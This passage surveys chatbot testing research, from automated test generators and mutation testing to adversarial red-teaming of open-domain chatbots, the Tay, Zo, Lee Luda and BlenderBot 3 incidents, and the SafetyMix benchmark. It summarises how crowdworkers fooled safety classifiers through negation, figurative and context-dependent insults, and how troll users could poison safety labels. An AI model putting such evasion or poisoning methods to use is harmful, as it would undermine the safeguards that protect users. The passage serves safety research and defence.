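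*Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) presents CTG (Chatbot Test Generator). CTG starts from Botium's tests, runs them on the live chatbot and records its replies as the correct ones. The resulting tests can detect later changes in the replies, but not mistakes that were already there when CTG recorded them. When the chatbot asks which service the user wants, CTG creates a separate test for each service on the list. It also clears the calendar between tests.

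The Asymob platform generates tests for coverage, meaning the share of a chatbot's design that the tests exercise. *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents* (2024) defines several coverage measures and describes how to generate tests that meet them, in some cases with as few tests as possible.

Tracer does not need the chatbot's files. *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses a language model to talk to the chatbot and work out what it can do. According to the tool's documentation, PyPI's *TRACER*, it first sends a few confusing messages to identify the chatbot's fallback reply. If it gets that reply later, it rephrases once and then changes the subject. Tracer uses what it finds to write profiles of users with particular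 goals, and a second program plays those users. By default, it holds three exploratory conversations of up to eight turns each. That may be enough for a pizza shop's chatbot, but one with dozens of intents would need many more.

### Comparing two answers: metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which needs no model answer, dates from 1998, according to *MORTAR* (2024). It can check numbers as well as paraphrases.

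A currency-conversion chatbot in Rapisarda's experiments reported that 30 dollars were worth 27.642 euros. A tester without that day's exchange rate can't tell whether this is right, but 60 dollars should be worth twice as much, 55.284 euros, allowing for a small change in the rate between the two questions. If the chatbot answers 27.642 again, it has probably ignored the new amount. Metamorphic tests like this one detect inconsistency, so they miss errors that a chatbot makes consistently. If it uses last year's rate for both answers, the second is still double the first and the test passes.

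Paraphrase tests can also give a chatbot a score. In *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019) took messages that a chatbot had matched to the right intent, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and checked whether the chatbot still matched them to the same intent. They define robustness as the share of paraphrases that reach the right intent. If 34 of 40 paraphrases of a booking request succeed, robustness is 0.85.

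The robustness figure depends on the quality of the paraphrases. A program might replace "book" in "book an appointment" with "volume", and a chatbot should not be penalized for failing to understand the result. If four of the six failures come from such paraphrases, the tester should discard them, and robustness rises to 34/36, or 0.94. Guichard's group scored each paraphrase in six ways, including how common it was on the web and whether the synonym survived translation into French and back, and dropped those with low scores. They preferred losing some good paraphrases to keeping bad ones.

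### Planting faults: mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A researcher makes many copies of a chatbot, plants one fault in each, and runs the same tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a faulty copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails. *MutaBot* (Urrico, Clerissi and Mariani, 2024) presents a tool that plants 24 kinds of fault in Dialogflow chatbots, such as deleting an intent or making a required detail optional. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues, 2025) extends the tool to Rasa.

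Some mutants should not count. A broken mutant does not work at all. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could detect it. Changing an intent's priority, for example, makes no difference if no other intent competes with it. The mutation score is therefore

killed / (generated − broken − equivalent)

Clerissi and colleagues generated 102 mutants (copies with deliberate changes) of one customer-service chatbot. They excluded 12 that were broken and 18 that were equivalent to the original. Botium's tests detected 31 of the remaining 72, a score of 43%. The tests may catch a higher or lower share of real faults, because developers' own mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

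### How much the generated tests cover and catch

Rapisarda and colleagues compared three of the tools on seven Dialogflow chatbots, running each test 15 times. They counted a test as wrong if it could fail even when the chatbot worked correctly.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
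| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Mutants killed | 47% | 45% | 57% |

CTG did best overall in an experiment run by its own developers. Its lead in correct tests comes almost entirely from one hotel-booking chatbot, for which 80% of Botium's 233 tests were wrong. Without that chatbot, about 93% of Botium's tests would have been correct, compared with about 95% of CTG's. On the appointment-scheduling chatbot, 43% of CTG's tests were wrong, compared with 24% of Botium's and none of Charm's, but CTG killed seven of the chatbot's 12 mutants, while Botium killed five and Charm four. CTG's advantage in covering entity values is more convincing, since it matched or beat the other tools on every chatbot that had entity values. However, its tests still omitted more than half of the values that the chatbots should recognise.

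Urrico and colleagues had earlier found that Botium's tests killed only 28 to 37% of mutants on three Dialogflow chatbots and missed all 17 faults planted in parameters. On three Rasa chatbots, Clerissi and colleagues got scores of 43 to 77%. Rasa chatbots may not be easier to test, though, because the Rasa version of the tool planted 11 kinds of fault, mostly deletions, which are the easiest to notice, and left out the parameter faults that Botium had missed. *Mutation Testing for Task-Oriented Chatbots* (2024) describes another tool that relies mainly on deletions, and Botium killed an average of 46% of that tool's Rasa mutants.

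Botium also leaves whole features untested. *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots* (Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Botium was tried on ten Rasa chatbots, seven had intents with no test. In one chatbot, Botium cut the value "New_Jersey" to "New", which broke the test. *Assessing Task-based Chatbots* (Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Botium did not test the fallback in any of ten Dialogflow chatbots. This is because Botium builds tests from training utterances, and developers rarely write utterances for messages the chatbot is not supposed to understand, even though real users often send them.

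All these experiments are small. In February 2026 Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues published a plan for a much larger one, with all five tools and 45 chatbots, 15 each from Dialogflow, Rasa and Amazon Lex. It would be three times as large as any earlier study. They hypothesize that current tools cannot test task chatbots comprehensively or generate reliable tests. They do not appear to have published any results yet. Only Botium works on all three platforms. Tracer will run only on the Rasa chatbots, and Charm and CTG only on the Dialogflow ones, so the study cannot compare Tracer with Charm or CTG on the same chatbot.

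### Why correct replies fail and wrong ones pass

Testers call a test flaky if its result varies from run to run. The hotel chatbot in Rapisarda's experiment could open its greeting with "Hi" or "Good day". All three tools generated a test that accepted only one of these, so the test failed whenever the chatbot used the other. Leftover data can also make a test flaky. If a test books Monday at nine and nobody clears the calendar, the slot will already be taken on the next run.

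Urrico and colleagues ran Botium's tests five times before planting any faults. For one home-automation chatbot, they discarded 28 of 95 tests because they were flaky or failed for no good reason. Neither they nor Rapisarda's group counted flaky tests separately, so it is unclear how common they are. Five runs are also too few to find every flaky test. A test that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five runs and a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of passing 15. The planned study will use five runs, so it will probably undercount tests that fail occasionally.

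Testers can avoid most failures caused by wording if they check only the intent, but then they miss wrong replies. Clerissi and colleagues planted a fault in a chatbot that plays rock paper scissors, which stopped it from storing the player's choice. When the player said "Paper", it replied "You chose None". Botium passed this reply because the chatbot had activated the right intent. A sensible compromise is to check only the part of the reply that matters. Botium can search a reply for a pattern, so a tester could require the word "Paper" and leave the rest open. Someone still has to decide which part of each reply matters.

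Most generated tests are also too short. According to Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues, current tools are mostly limited to one request and one response. When a tool generates a later step in a conversation, it may omit the steps that should come before it. Botium generated a test for the currency chatbot that began with "now into Euros" without first giving an amount, so the chatbot rejected it. In a food-ordering chatbot, Clerissi and colleagues removed the question about the delivery address. Botium missed the fault because none of its tests selected home delivery and then continued the conversation. Across the three Rasa chatbots, Botium caught only 23 to 58% of faults in conversation flow.

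Tests built from a chatbot's design can show only whether the chatbot follows that design, however long the test conversations are. If Tay's repeat command was a rule in a file, a tool like Botium could have found the rule, sent "repeat after me" with some harmless text, and marked the echo as correct. Questioning the rule itself would still have required a feature review.

### What carries over to large language models

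A chatbot built on a large language model usually has no list of intents, no training utterances for each one and no fixed replies. Tools that read these definitions therefore don't work on it, and a test cannot check which intent it activated. Matching the exact text of a reply is also of little use, so testers often have another language model judge the reply. Some chatbots combine intents with a language model. Of the 193 Rasa chatbots that Masserini and colleagues collected in 2025, 10% used OpenAI's services.

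Testers can still measure coverage if someone writes down what the chatbot is supposed to do. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* reports that tools which generate all their tests from a document in one pass concentrate on its most prominent topic and leave most of the chatbot's abilities untested. It proposes mapping those abilities, tracking which ones the tests have reached, and aiming each new round at abilities not yet tested. Asymob does something similar with intents.

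Simulated users are easier to reuse, since they need only a chatbot to talk to. To find ideas for tests, the program in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) analyses the chatbot's code, questions its developers and searches the research literature. It then plays users who try to make the chatbot fail.

Metamorphic testing also works without design files, and researchers have extended it from single messages to whole conversations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how *MORTAR* alters conversations in some ways that should preserve their context and in others that should change it. In the licence example, a remark about the weather halfway through should not affect the booking, while a change from Monday to Tuesday should change only the date.

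Mutation testing is harder to transfer. A developer could plant a fault by deleting a line from the chatbot's instructions, but if the original chatbot already fails a test 5% of the time, one failure by the mutant is weak evidence that the test caught the planted fault. The developer would have to run the test many times on both versions and compare their failure rates, which could become expensive with hundreds of mutants.

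Checks on what the chatbot has done work almost unchanged for chatbots that use language models. Masserini argues that testers should look at a system's actions and internal state as well as its replies. A language model may confirm the licence appointment in many different ways, but afterwards the calendar should contain exactly one new appointment, for a driving licence, next Monday. An ordinary program can check that without interpreting the reply, provided the tester clears the calendar before each run.

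## Hostile testers before release, 2017 to 2021

Scripted tests are much less useful for a chatbot that talks about anything than for one that books appointments. After Tay, developers of open-ended chatbots relied mainly on lists of forbidden words. Starting in 2019, researchers at Facebook instead paid people to attack their systems before release, and trained new versions on the attacks that worked.

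### Zo and keyword blocking

Tay had scripted answers on a few sensitive subjects, but its successor, Zo, refused to discuss some subjects. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo would discuss Christianity but not the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even if the user's remark was friendly or neutral.

The simplest way to produce such refusals is a keyword block, in which software searches each message for words and parts of words that the developer has listed. If it finds one, it discards the chatbot's reply or sends a canned reply. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes wordfilter, a free list by the bot-maker Darius Kazemi, which rejects a tweet if any part of it matches. Zo's refusals fit this pattern, though Microsoft may have used something more elaborate.

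A keyword block refuses some harmless messages. For example, a fragment that catches a slur against Pakistanis also catches the word "Pakistan". Kazemi said he was willing to lose "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to keep slurs out. That is a reasonable choice for a bot that posts jokes, but a chatbot using the same list would refuse someone who mentions growing up in Pakistan. Schlesinger and colleagues object that the list makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

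The block also lets through harmful sentences made of ordinary words. In July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in a conversation about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. Blocking "Qur'an" would stop that sentence, but it would also refuse everyone else who mentions the book. Two months later Schlesinger's group asked Zo what it thought of A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. Zo answered with "Choctaw", the name of a people from the southeast of North America, as if indigenous nations were interchangeable. No sensible list of blocked words would include "Choctaw". The researchers wanted developers to collect conversations in which people discuss race respectfully and train chatbots on them.

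Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, tested how well a word list detects unsafe messages, using 500 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. The list flagged 15 of the 217 unsafe messages, a recall of 7%. It also flagged one harmless message, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were unsafe, was 94%. It classified about 59% of all the messages correctly, compared with about 57% for a program that never flagged anything. People trying to provoke a bot have a reason to avoid obvious swear words, so the list would probably catch a larger share of unsafe messages from ordinary users.

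On the same messages, a machine-learning classifier found 107 of the 217, with 45 false alarms. The classifier came from an experiment that Facebook's researchers had published two years earlier.

### Build it, break it, fix it

A safety classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into safe and offensive. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried to build one that people could not easily fool. They took the name and idea from a secure programming contest.

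The researchers built the first version of the classifier by training BERT, an existing language model, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. They then asked paid crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn up to five game points, with two tries at each, but the points did not affect their pay.

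After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier with most of those messages included and kept a tenth aside for testing. They added nine harmless messages for every offensive one, the same proportion as in the Wikipedia data. They repeated the process twice, and in these later rounds a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the latest version. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained a separate classifier on those.

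The table gives each version's F1 score for detecting offensive messages. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. The word list has a precision of 94% but a recall of 7%, so its F1 is only 13.

| Test messages | Original | Trained on ordinary insults | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
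| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

Some versions scored zero because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled them. The second and last columns of scores show that the content of the extra training messages mattered far more than their number. Both classifiers had 3,000 extra offensive messages, but the one trained on ordinary insults scored 13.7 on the third round of attacks, while the one trained on attacks scored 59.9.

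That 59.9 still overstates the final classifier's performance, because it had trained on other messages from the same round. The workers' scores are better evidence, since the version they attacked had not been trained on their messages. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The attacks also became subtler. About 18% of the ordinary insults contained a listed swear word, compared with 1.2% of third-round attacks. Workers turned to negation, to figures of speech such as snakes hiding in the grass, and to remarks that are offensive only to a reader who knows, for instance, that many cultures disapprove of eating cats.

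The extra training raised the classifier's recall on the Wikipedia comments from 82% to 86% but lowered its precision from 85% to 71%. Nearly three in ten of the comments that the final version flagged were harmless, so the classifier now had a milder form of the keyword block's problem of refusing innocent messages.

In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively. When one speaker mentioned working at a gas station, a worker replied that they needed to follow their dream of not working at one, which is an insult only in that context. Workers' scores went back up to 2.89, although they faced the best classifier so far. The paper also reports that 77% of messages in this round got past both classifiers, which with two tries per point should give a score of about 4.7. The two figures are inconsistent, but either way the task had become easier. Retraining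 helped again, and a classifier that read the earlier turns scored 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the last message.

### Attacking the bot over several turns

All these workers were attacking a classifier, whereas Tay's users had tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, therefore had crowdworkers talk to chatbots for 14 turns and try to goad them into unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The method, which the researchers called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, produced 5,784 conversations with nearly 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

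Most workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers caught. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive topics, the bots wrote more offensive messages even though the workers wrote fewer. Workers also improved with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, which the researchers attributed to workers learning that bot's weaknesses.

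Xu's group used the conversations to train a new classifier and compared it with other safeguards on BlenderBot, Facebook's 2020 open-domain chatbot, which had learned to converse mainly from Reddit. Most of the safeguards were filters. If the classifier flagged either the user's message or the bot's draft reply, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. For example, when a user said he made fun of old people, the unprotected bot agreed that old people are gross, while the filtered bot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

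Another approach was to build the same behaviour into the model. Where a reply in the training data contained or followed offensive language, the researchers replaced it with a change of subject, so that the bot would learn to change the subject without a filter. Anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its filter, but behaviour learned in training is harder to remove.

To compare the safeguards, they took 180 of the hostile conversations, cut each one short, and had every bot write the next reply, which three people then judged. They also measured how often each bot changed the subject in ordinary chat, and how often people preferred its conversations to the unprotected bot's.

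| Safeguard | Safe replies under attack | Changes of subject in ordinary chat | Preferred to unprotected bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Changes of subject learned in training | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Filter using the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| Filter using a newer classifier, without the bot attacks | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
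| Filter trained on the bot attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| The same, plus the topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

Only the 37% result differs from an even split by more than chance would explain. People did not enjoy a bot that kept avoiding politics, religion and medicine, but the other safeguards reduced conversation quality little or not at all. The filter trained on attacks did best overall because it stopped most unsafe replies and almost never interrupted an ordinary chat. Adding the topic filter improved its score by only four replies out of 180 but made the bot change the subject far more often.

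The comparison somewhat favours the filter trained on attacks. The 180 conversations came from attacks on six bots, one of which used the newer classifier and none of which used this filter, so the attackers had no chance to learn its weaknesses. Because workers learned quickly, the filter would probably have scored below 94.4% against people attacking it directly.

Word lists did badly here too. When the researchers stopped BlenderBot from using any listed word, the share of its replies to Reddit posts that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%, or to 7.9% with a different list, because the bot could still be offensive without those words. Removing unsafe posts from the training data worked better, cutting the flagged share from 15.9% to 5.8% in a smaller model. But Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained without examples of abuse may not respond to it appropriately, and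 may simply copy the user's words.

Even the best filter missed some simple questions. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

These figures describe chatbots and classifiers that developers no longer use. BlenderBot 3 still used classifiers of this kind in 2022. Developers of large language models then moved towards training the model itself to refuse, having red teams attack it, and using other language models to write attacks and judge the replies. They still turn successful attacks into training data.

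### Three ways a reply can do harm

By 2021 the researchers had come to think that offensive language was only part of the problem. The 2021 paper by Dinan and colleagues divides harmful replies into three groups.

| Name | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator, or Tay, effect | Produces harmful content itself | Tay tweeted that it hated feminists |
| Yea-sayer, or ELIZA, effect | Agrees with harmful content, or answers it badly | A tester told Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo replied "Heck women:(" |
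| Impostor effect | Gives unsafe advice where a mistake could injure someone | A person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks he could have that night |

In one study, a man asked Siri a question about drinks. Siri responded by setting an alarm for 10 p.m. labelled with his back pain, and he concluded he could drink until then. The researchers judged that this could have killed him. The exchange contained no offensive words, so neither a word list nor a classifier for insults would have flagged it.

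The groups require different tests. For the first group, the researchers sent chatbots 180 messages in each of four settings, ranging from friendly chat to deliberate attack, and ran three automatic detectors on the replies. At least one detector flagged 2.8% of BlenderBot's replies to friendly messages and 23.3% of its replies to attacks. Not every flag was correct, since one detector flagged the bot for saying that it preferred whiskey to wine.

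For the second group, they sent insulting generalisations in three wordings, which amounts to a metamorphic test. BlenderBot failed it, replying "I know, right?" to the claim that women are usually foolish but disagreeing when the user wrote "I think women are foolish".

The automatic judging failed as well. One check treated any reply containing a negative word as disagreement. More than half the replies from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit, began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree with the insult. That check counted only 4% of DialoGPT's replies as endorsing the insult, while a safety classifier flagged 72% of its replies. The researchers also labelled 75 replies by hand and concluded that agreement was the wrong thing to measure. A bot that answers a slur by saying it doesn't understand has not agreed with it, but the reply may still be poor.

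They had no test for unsafe advice, because they knew of no free tool that could recognise when someone talking to a chatbot needed medical or emergency help. They recommended building one and having the chatbot give expert-written answers in such cases. Changing the subject at random, the best safeguard of 2020, would be a terrible response to a user who mentions suicide.

The taxonomy sorts replies by what they do, not by what caused them. Text that users dictated to Tay and sentences that Tay built from existing data both count as the Tay effect, but a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

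### Deciding whether to release

Xu and colleagues asked, without answering, whether a chatbot that fails 3.4% of the time under attack is safe enough to release. The 2021 paper offers researchers a framework of eight considerations for making that decision. It applies the framework to publishing a model for others to download and to putting a small demonstration on a website.

For the demonstration, the team first states the chatbot's intended use and considers what else people might do with it. It then works out who the audience will be, including people it did not have in mind. Next it imagines possible benefits and harms, partly by asking how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story, and tests the chatbot for both. It also consults people outside the team, such as experts or members of groups the chatbot might harm.

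The remaining considerations concern the release itself. The team sets policies, such as a password requirement, a minimum age or a limit on the number of users. It tells people that they are talking to a machine and describes its known faults. It also gives them a way to report problems and uses the reports to improve the model.

These policies determine what the team can still do if its tests missed something. It can close a demonstration within minutes, but it cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded, so publishing a model calls for stronger evidence beforehand. The authors suggest releasing such a model only on request, or in stages.

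The framework sets no pass mark and is not meant to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. A team could work through all eight considerations and still release a bad chatbot. But a team that wrote down honest answers about audience and policies would have struggled to justify releasing Tay to all of Twitter at once.

### Lee Luda

The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 22 December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers.

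Users soon shared screenshots of offensive replies. Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021) reports that it also said it would "rather die" than have a disability. Members of some online communities worked out how to draw it into sexual conversations. According to one account in the AI Incident Database, some replies contained names, addresses and bank account numbers.

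Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January 2021 and apologised, describing it as "a childlike AI that has just started talking with people". Lee Jae-woong, the former head of the car-sharing company Socar, disagreed with people who blamed the users and wrote that Scatter Lab should have taken measures against hate speech before launch. Four days after the suspension, Scatter Lab said it would destroy Luda's database and algorithms (The Korea Times, 2021).

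By then the training data had also caused a scandal. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people for Luda without their consent. These people had given their private chats to two of the company's other apps for analysis. The developers had put the number at 100 billion messages. In April 2021 the regulator found eight violations of the law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the people who sued up to 400,000 won each. It rejected the company's argument that it had disguised their identities well enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab has appealed.

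Hostile testers could easily have found the remarks about minorities by asking open questions about sensitive topics, as Xu's revised instructions recommended, if Luda was already making them before launch. If one in ten of its answers to such questions was offensive, 30 questions would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one offensive answer. But according to some reports, users trained Luda to talk this way through a feature that adapted it to them. In that case, testers would have found the fault only by using that feature as hostile users did. As with Tay, screenshots cannot show which explanation is right.

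Facebook's classifiers had learned from English messages labelled by people in the United States, so Scatter Lab could not have used them as they were. It would have had to repeat the work in Korean, with testers who knew Korean slurs and prejudices.

Testers would probably have found the sexual conversations too, but preventing them would have been harder. Xu's topic filter recognised 88% of messages from conversations about politics, but only 32% of those from conversations about sex and relationships. The researchers suspected that the filter had learned from pornographic forums, where people don't write the way two people flirting do.

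It is less certain that testers would have caught the leaked personal details. A tester could have asked Luda where it lived or for its bank account number, but would not have known whether the answer was invented or belonged to a real person. Scatter Lab could have checked the answer against the original messages, but searching those messages for addresses and account numbers before training would have been simpler.

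Testers could not have discovered by talking to Luda that people had not agreed to the use of their messages. Somebody at Scatter Lab would have had to ask where the data came from and read what users of the two apps had accepted. That check is closer to the feature review that might have removed Tay's repeat command than to hostile testing. Dinan and colleagues mention Luda as an example of a privacy leak but leave privacy outside their three groups, so a company could have passed all their tests and still faced the fine and the lawsuit.

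## Learning from live users when some are hostile, 2022 to 2026

Facebook's researchers had so far paid people to attack their chatbots. In August 2022 the company, by then called Meta, put a new chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website so that later versions could learn from conversations with strangers. Some of these strangers were bound to be hostile, as some of Tay's users had been, so the researchers kept the model fixed while people used it and developed filters to remove hostile users' contributions before training the next version. The filters worked well against simulated hostile users but made little difference with real users, partly because most of the real users' bad feedback was probably sincere.

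### How BlenderBot 3 collected feedback

BlenderBot 3 could chat about any subject, search the internet and keep notes on what a user told it. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue for learning from the public because paying people to talk to a chatbot becomes too expensive at a large scale, and paid testers may not talk about what interests ordinary users.

Meta opened the bot only to adults in the United States. Each user had to acknowledge that the bot might say untrue or offensive things, promise not to provoke it deliberately, and agree that Meta could publish conversations for research after removing identifying details. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, shared the conversation unless the user unticked it. Some users may never have noticed the box, but they had agreed to terms that described this use, unlike the people whose private messages were used to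 build Lee Luda.

Each reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down next to it. Users who chose thumbs-down could say that the reply was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

A safety classifier and a list of forbidden words checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either check flagged either message, the bot changed the subject. This design was much like the best safeguard in Facebook's 2020 experiments. The researchers also added prepared answers for self-harm and medical subjects.

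The most important difference from the popular account of Tay is that Shuster and colleagues planned to train their model in large batches. They called their approach "continual learning", but a footnote specifies that "the model is not updated online". A hostile user could add bad examples to the data for the next version, but could not change what the chatbot told the next visitor.

The researchers knew before launch that people could provoke the model. Without the safety checks, at least one of three automatic detectors flagged 1.1% of its replies to friendly messages and 27.8% of its replies to the most hostile ones. They also ran a small public trial with the checks on, using advertisements to attract visitors. Users marked about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

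### What happened after launch

The site opened on Friday 5 August. By Monday, Fortune (2022) was reporting that the bot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the bot also told people it was a Christian and a plumber. Its opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranged from "a good businessman" to "a bad person".

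Users cannot have trained the bot to say these things, because Meta had not yet trained it on any of their conversations. The replies must have come from the model as released, its internet searches, or what a user had told it in the same conversation. Training in batches has the practical advantage that developers can narrow down the causes this way, which nobody could do for Tay.

Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but Meta left BlenderBot 3 running. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's fundamental AI research, defended the decision in a note added to Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the bot's offensive replies painful but said public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. The site had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged about 290 of 260,000 replies (0.11%) as inappropriate.

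The true number was probably much higher. Xu, Ju and colleagues later analysed 2.76 million of the bot's replies in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Users had flagged about 0.1% of the replies as inappropriate, but paid raters judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate, so users had reported at most about one such reply in ten. The raters also judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be "good".

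The users in the advertising trial were also unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues report that people who came through the advertisements were much less hostile and talked less about politics and Meta than those who came after the press coverage. A small rollout limits the damage, but its users may differ from those who arrive once a chatbot is in the news.

Meta collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers classed about 30% of participants' conversations as adversarial, meaning that the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. They acknowledged that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and imperfect. The bot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% of the time in the others.

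### Simulated hostile users: the SafetyMix benchmark

Before training on such data, Meta's researchers needed to know how much damage hostile users could do and which filters would limit it. They couldn't measure either on real conversations because nobody knows for certain which users are hostile. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark with simulated users whose behaviour the researchers controlled.

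The researchers took messages from the 2019 Build it Break it Fix it experiment, which already had reliable labels of "safe" or "unsafe". In each run they divided 200 messages among simulated users, about ten each. Half the users were honest "helpers", who kept the correct labels, and half were hostile "trolls", who gave wrong ones. The researchers then trained a safety classifier on all the labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Their accuracy measure weighted safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that called everything safe would score 50%.

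The researchers compared several ways of cleaning the data. Most begin with cross-validation. The researchers split the training messages into groups, train a model on all but one group, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining group. They repeat this until every message has a prediction, and treat a label as suspect if it differs from the prediction.

Filtering by message removes every suspect label. Filtering by user removes all data from any user whose labels are suspect too often. The combined filter removes all data from the worst users and suspect labels from everyone else. A fourth method, explained below, gives each message a weighted score. The table shows the classifier's error after each method and, for comparison, after perfect removal of the wrong labels.

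| What the hostile half does | No filter | By message | By user | Combined | Weighted score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users are honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Reverses 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Reverses 80% of labels on subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Labels mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
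| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Submits only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Hostile users who reversed most of their labels raised the error from 4% to 31%, and the combined filter reduced it to 12%. Even perfect removal of the wrong labels left it at 8%, because fewer messages remained to learn from. Against these users, filtering by user alone did worse than filtering by message because it also discarded the fifth of their labels that were right.

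Against the same trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the wrong labels, but nearly half of what it removed had been labelled correctly. Losing that much good data matters when there are only 200 messages, but a developer with millions of live messages could tolerate it. When every user was honest, the filter raised the error by only one percentage point.

The last row shows a serious weakness against users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. They submit only abuse that is hard for a classifier to recognise, and they mark all of it as safe. The honest users in this test submit only ordinary messages, so the training data contain no subtle abuse with the right label. The model used for checking therefore learns to label subtle abuse as safe, which matches the trolls' labels. Filtering by message caught only 12% of those labels, and 71% of what it removed was correctly labelled.

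Filtering by user caught 63% of these trolls' messages and removed nothing else, yet the final error rose to 38%. This result is harder to explain, and Ju and colleagues give no reason for it. They say that such attacks seem realistic and that later research should deal with them.

### Scoring a message by its author's record

The combined filter makes two yes-or-no decisions, one about the user and one about the message. The weighted score instead lets a user's record count for or against each message. It starts from the message's trustworthiness, f, which is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label. If the model thinks a message is 90% likely to be unsafe and the user marked it safe, f is 0.1. The score is

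score = α × f(this message) + (1 − α) × average f of the author's other messages

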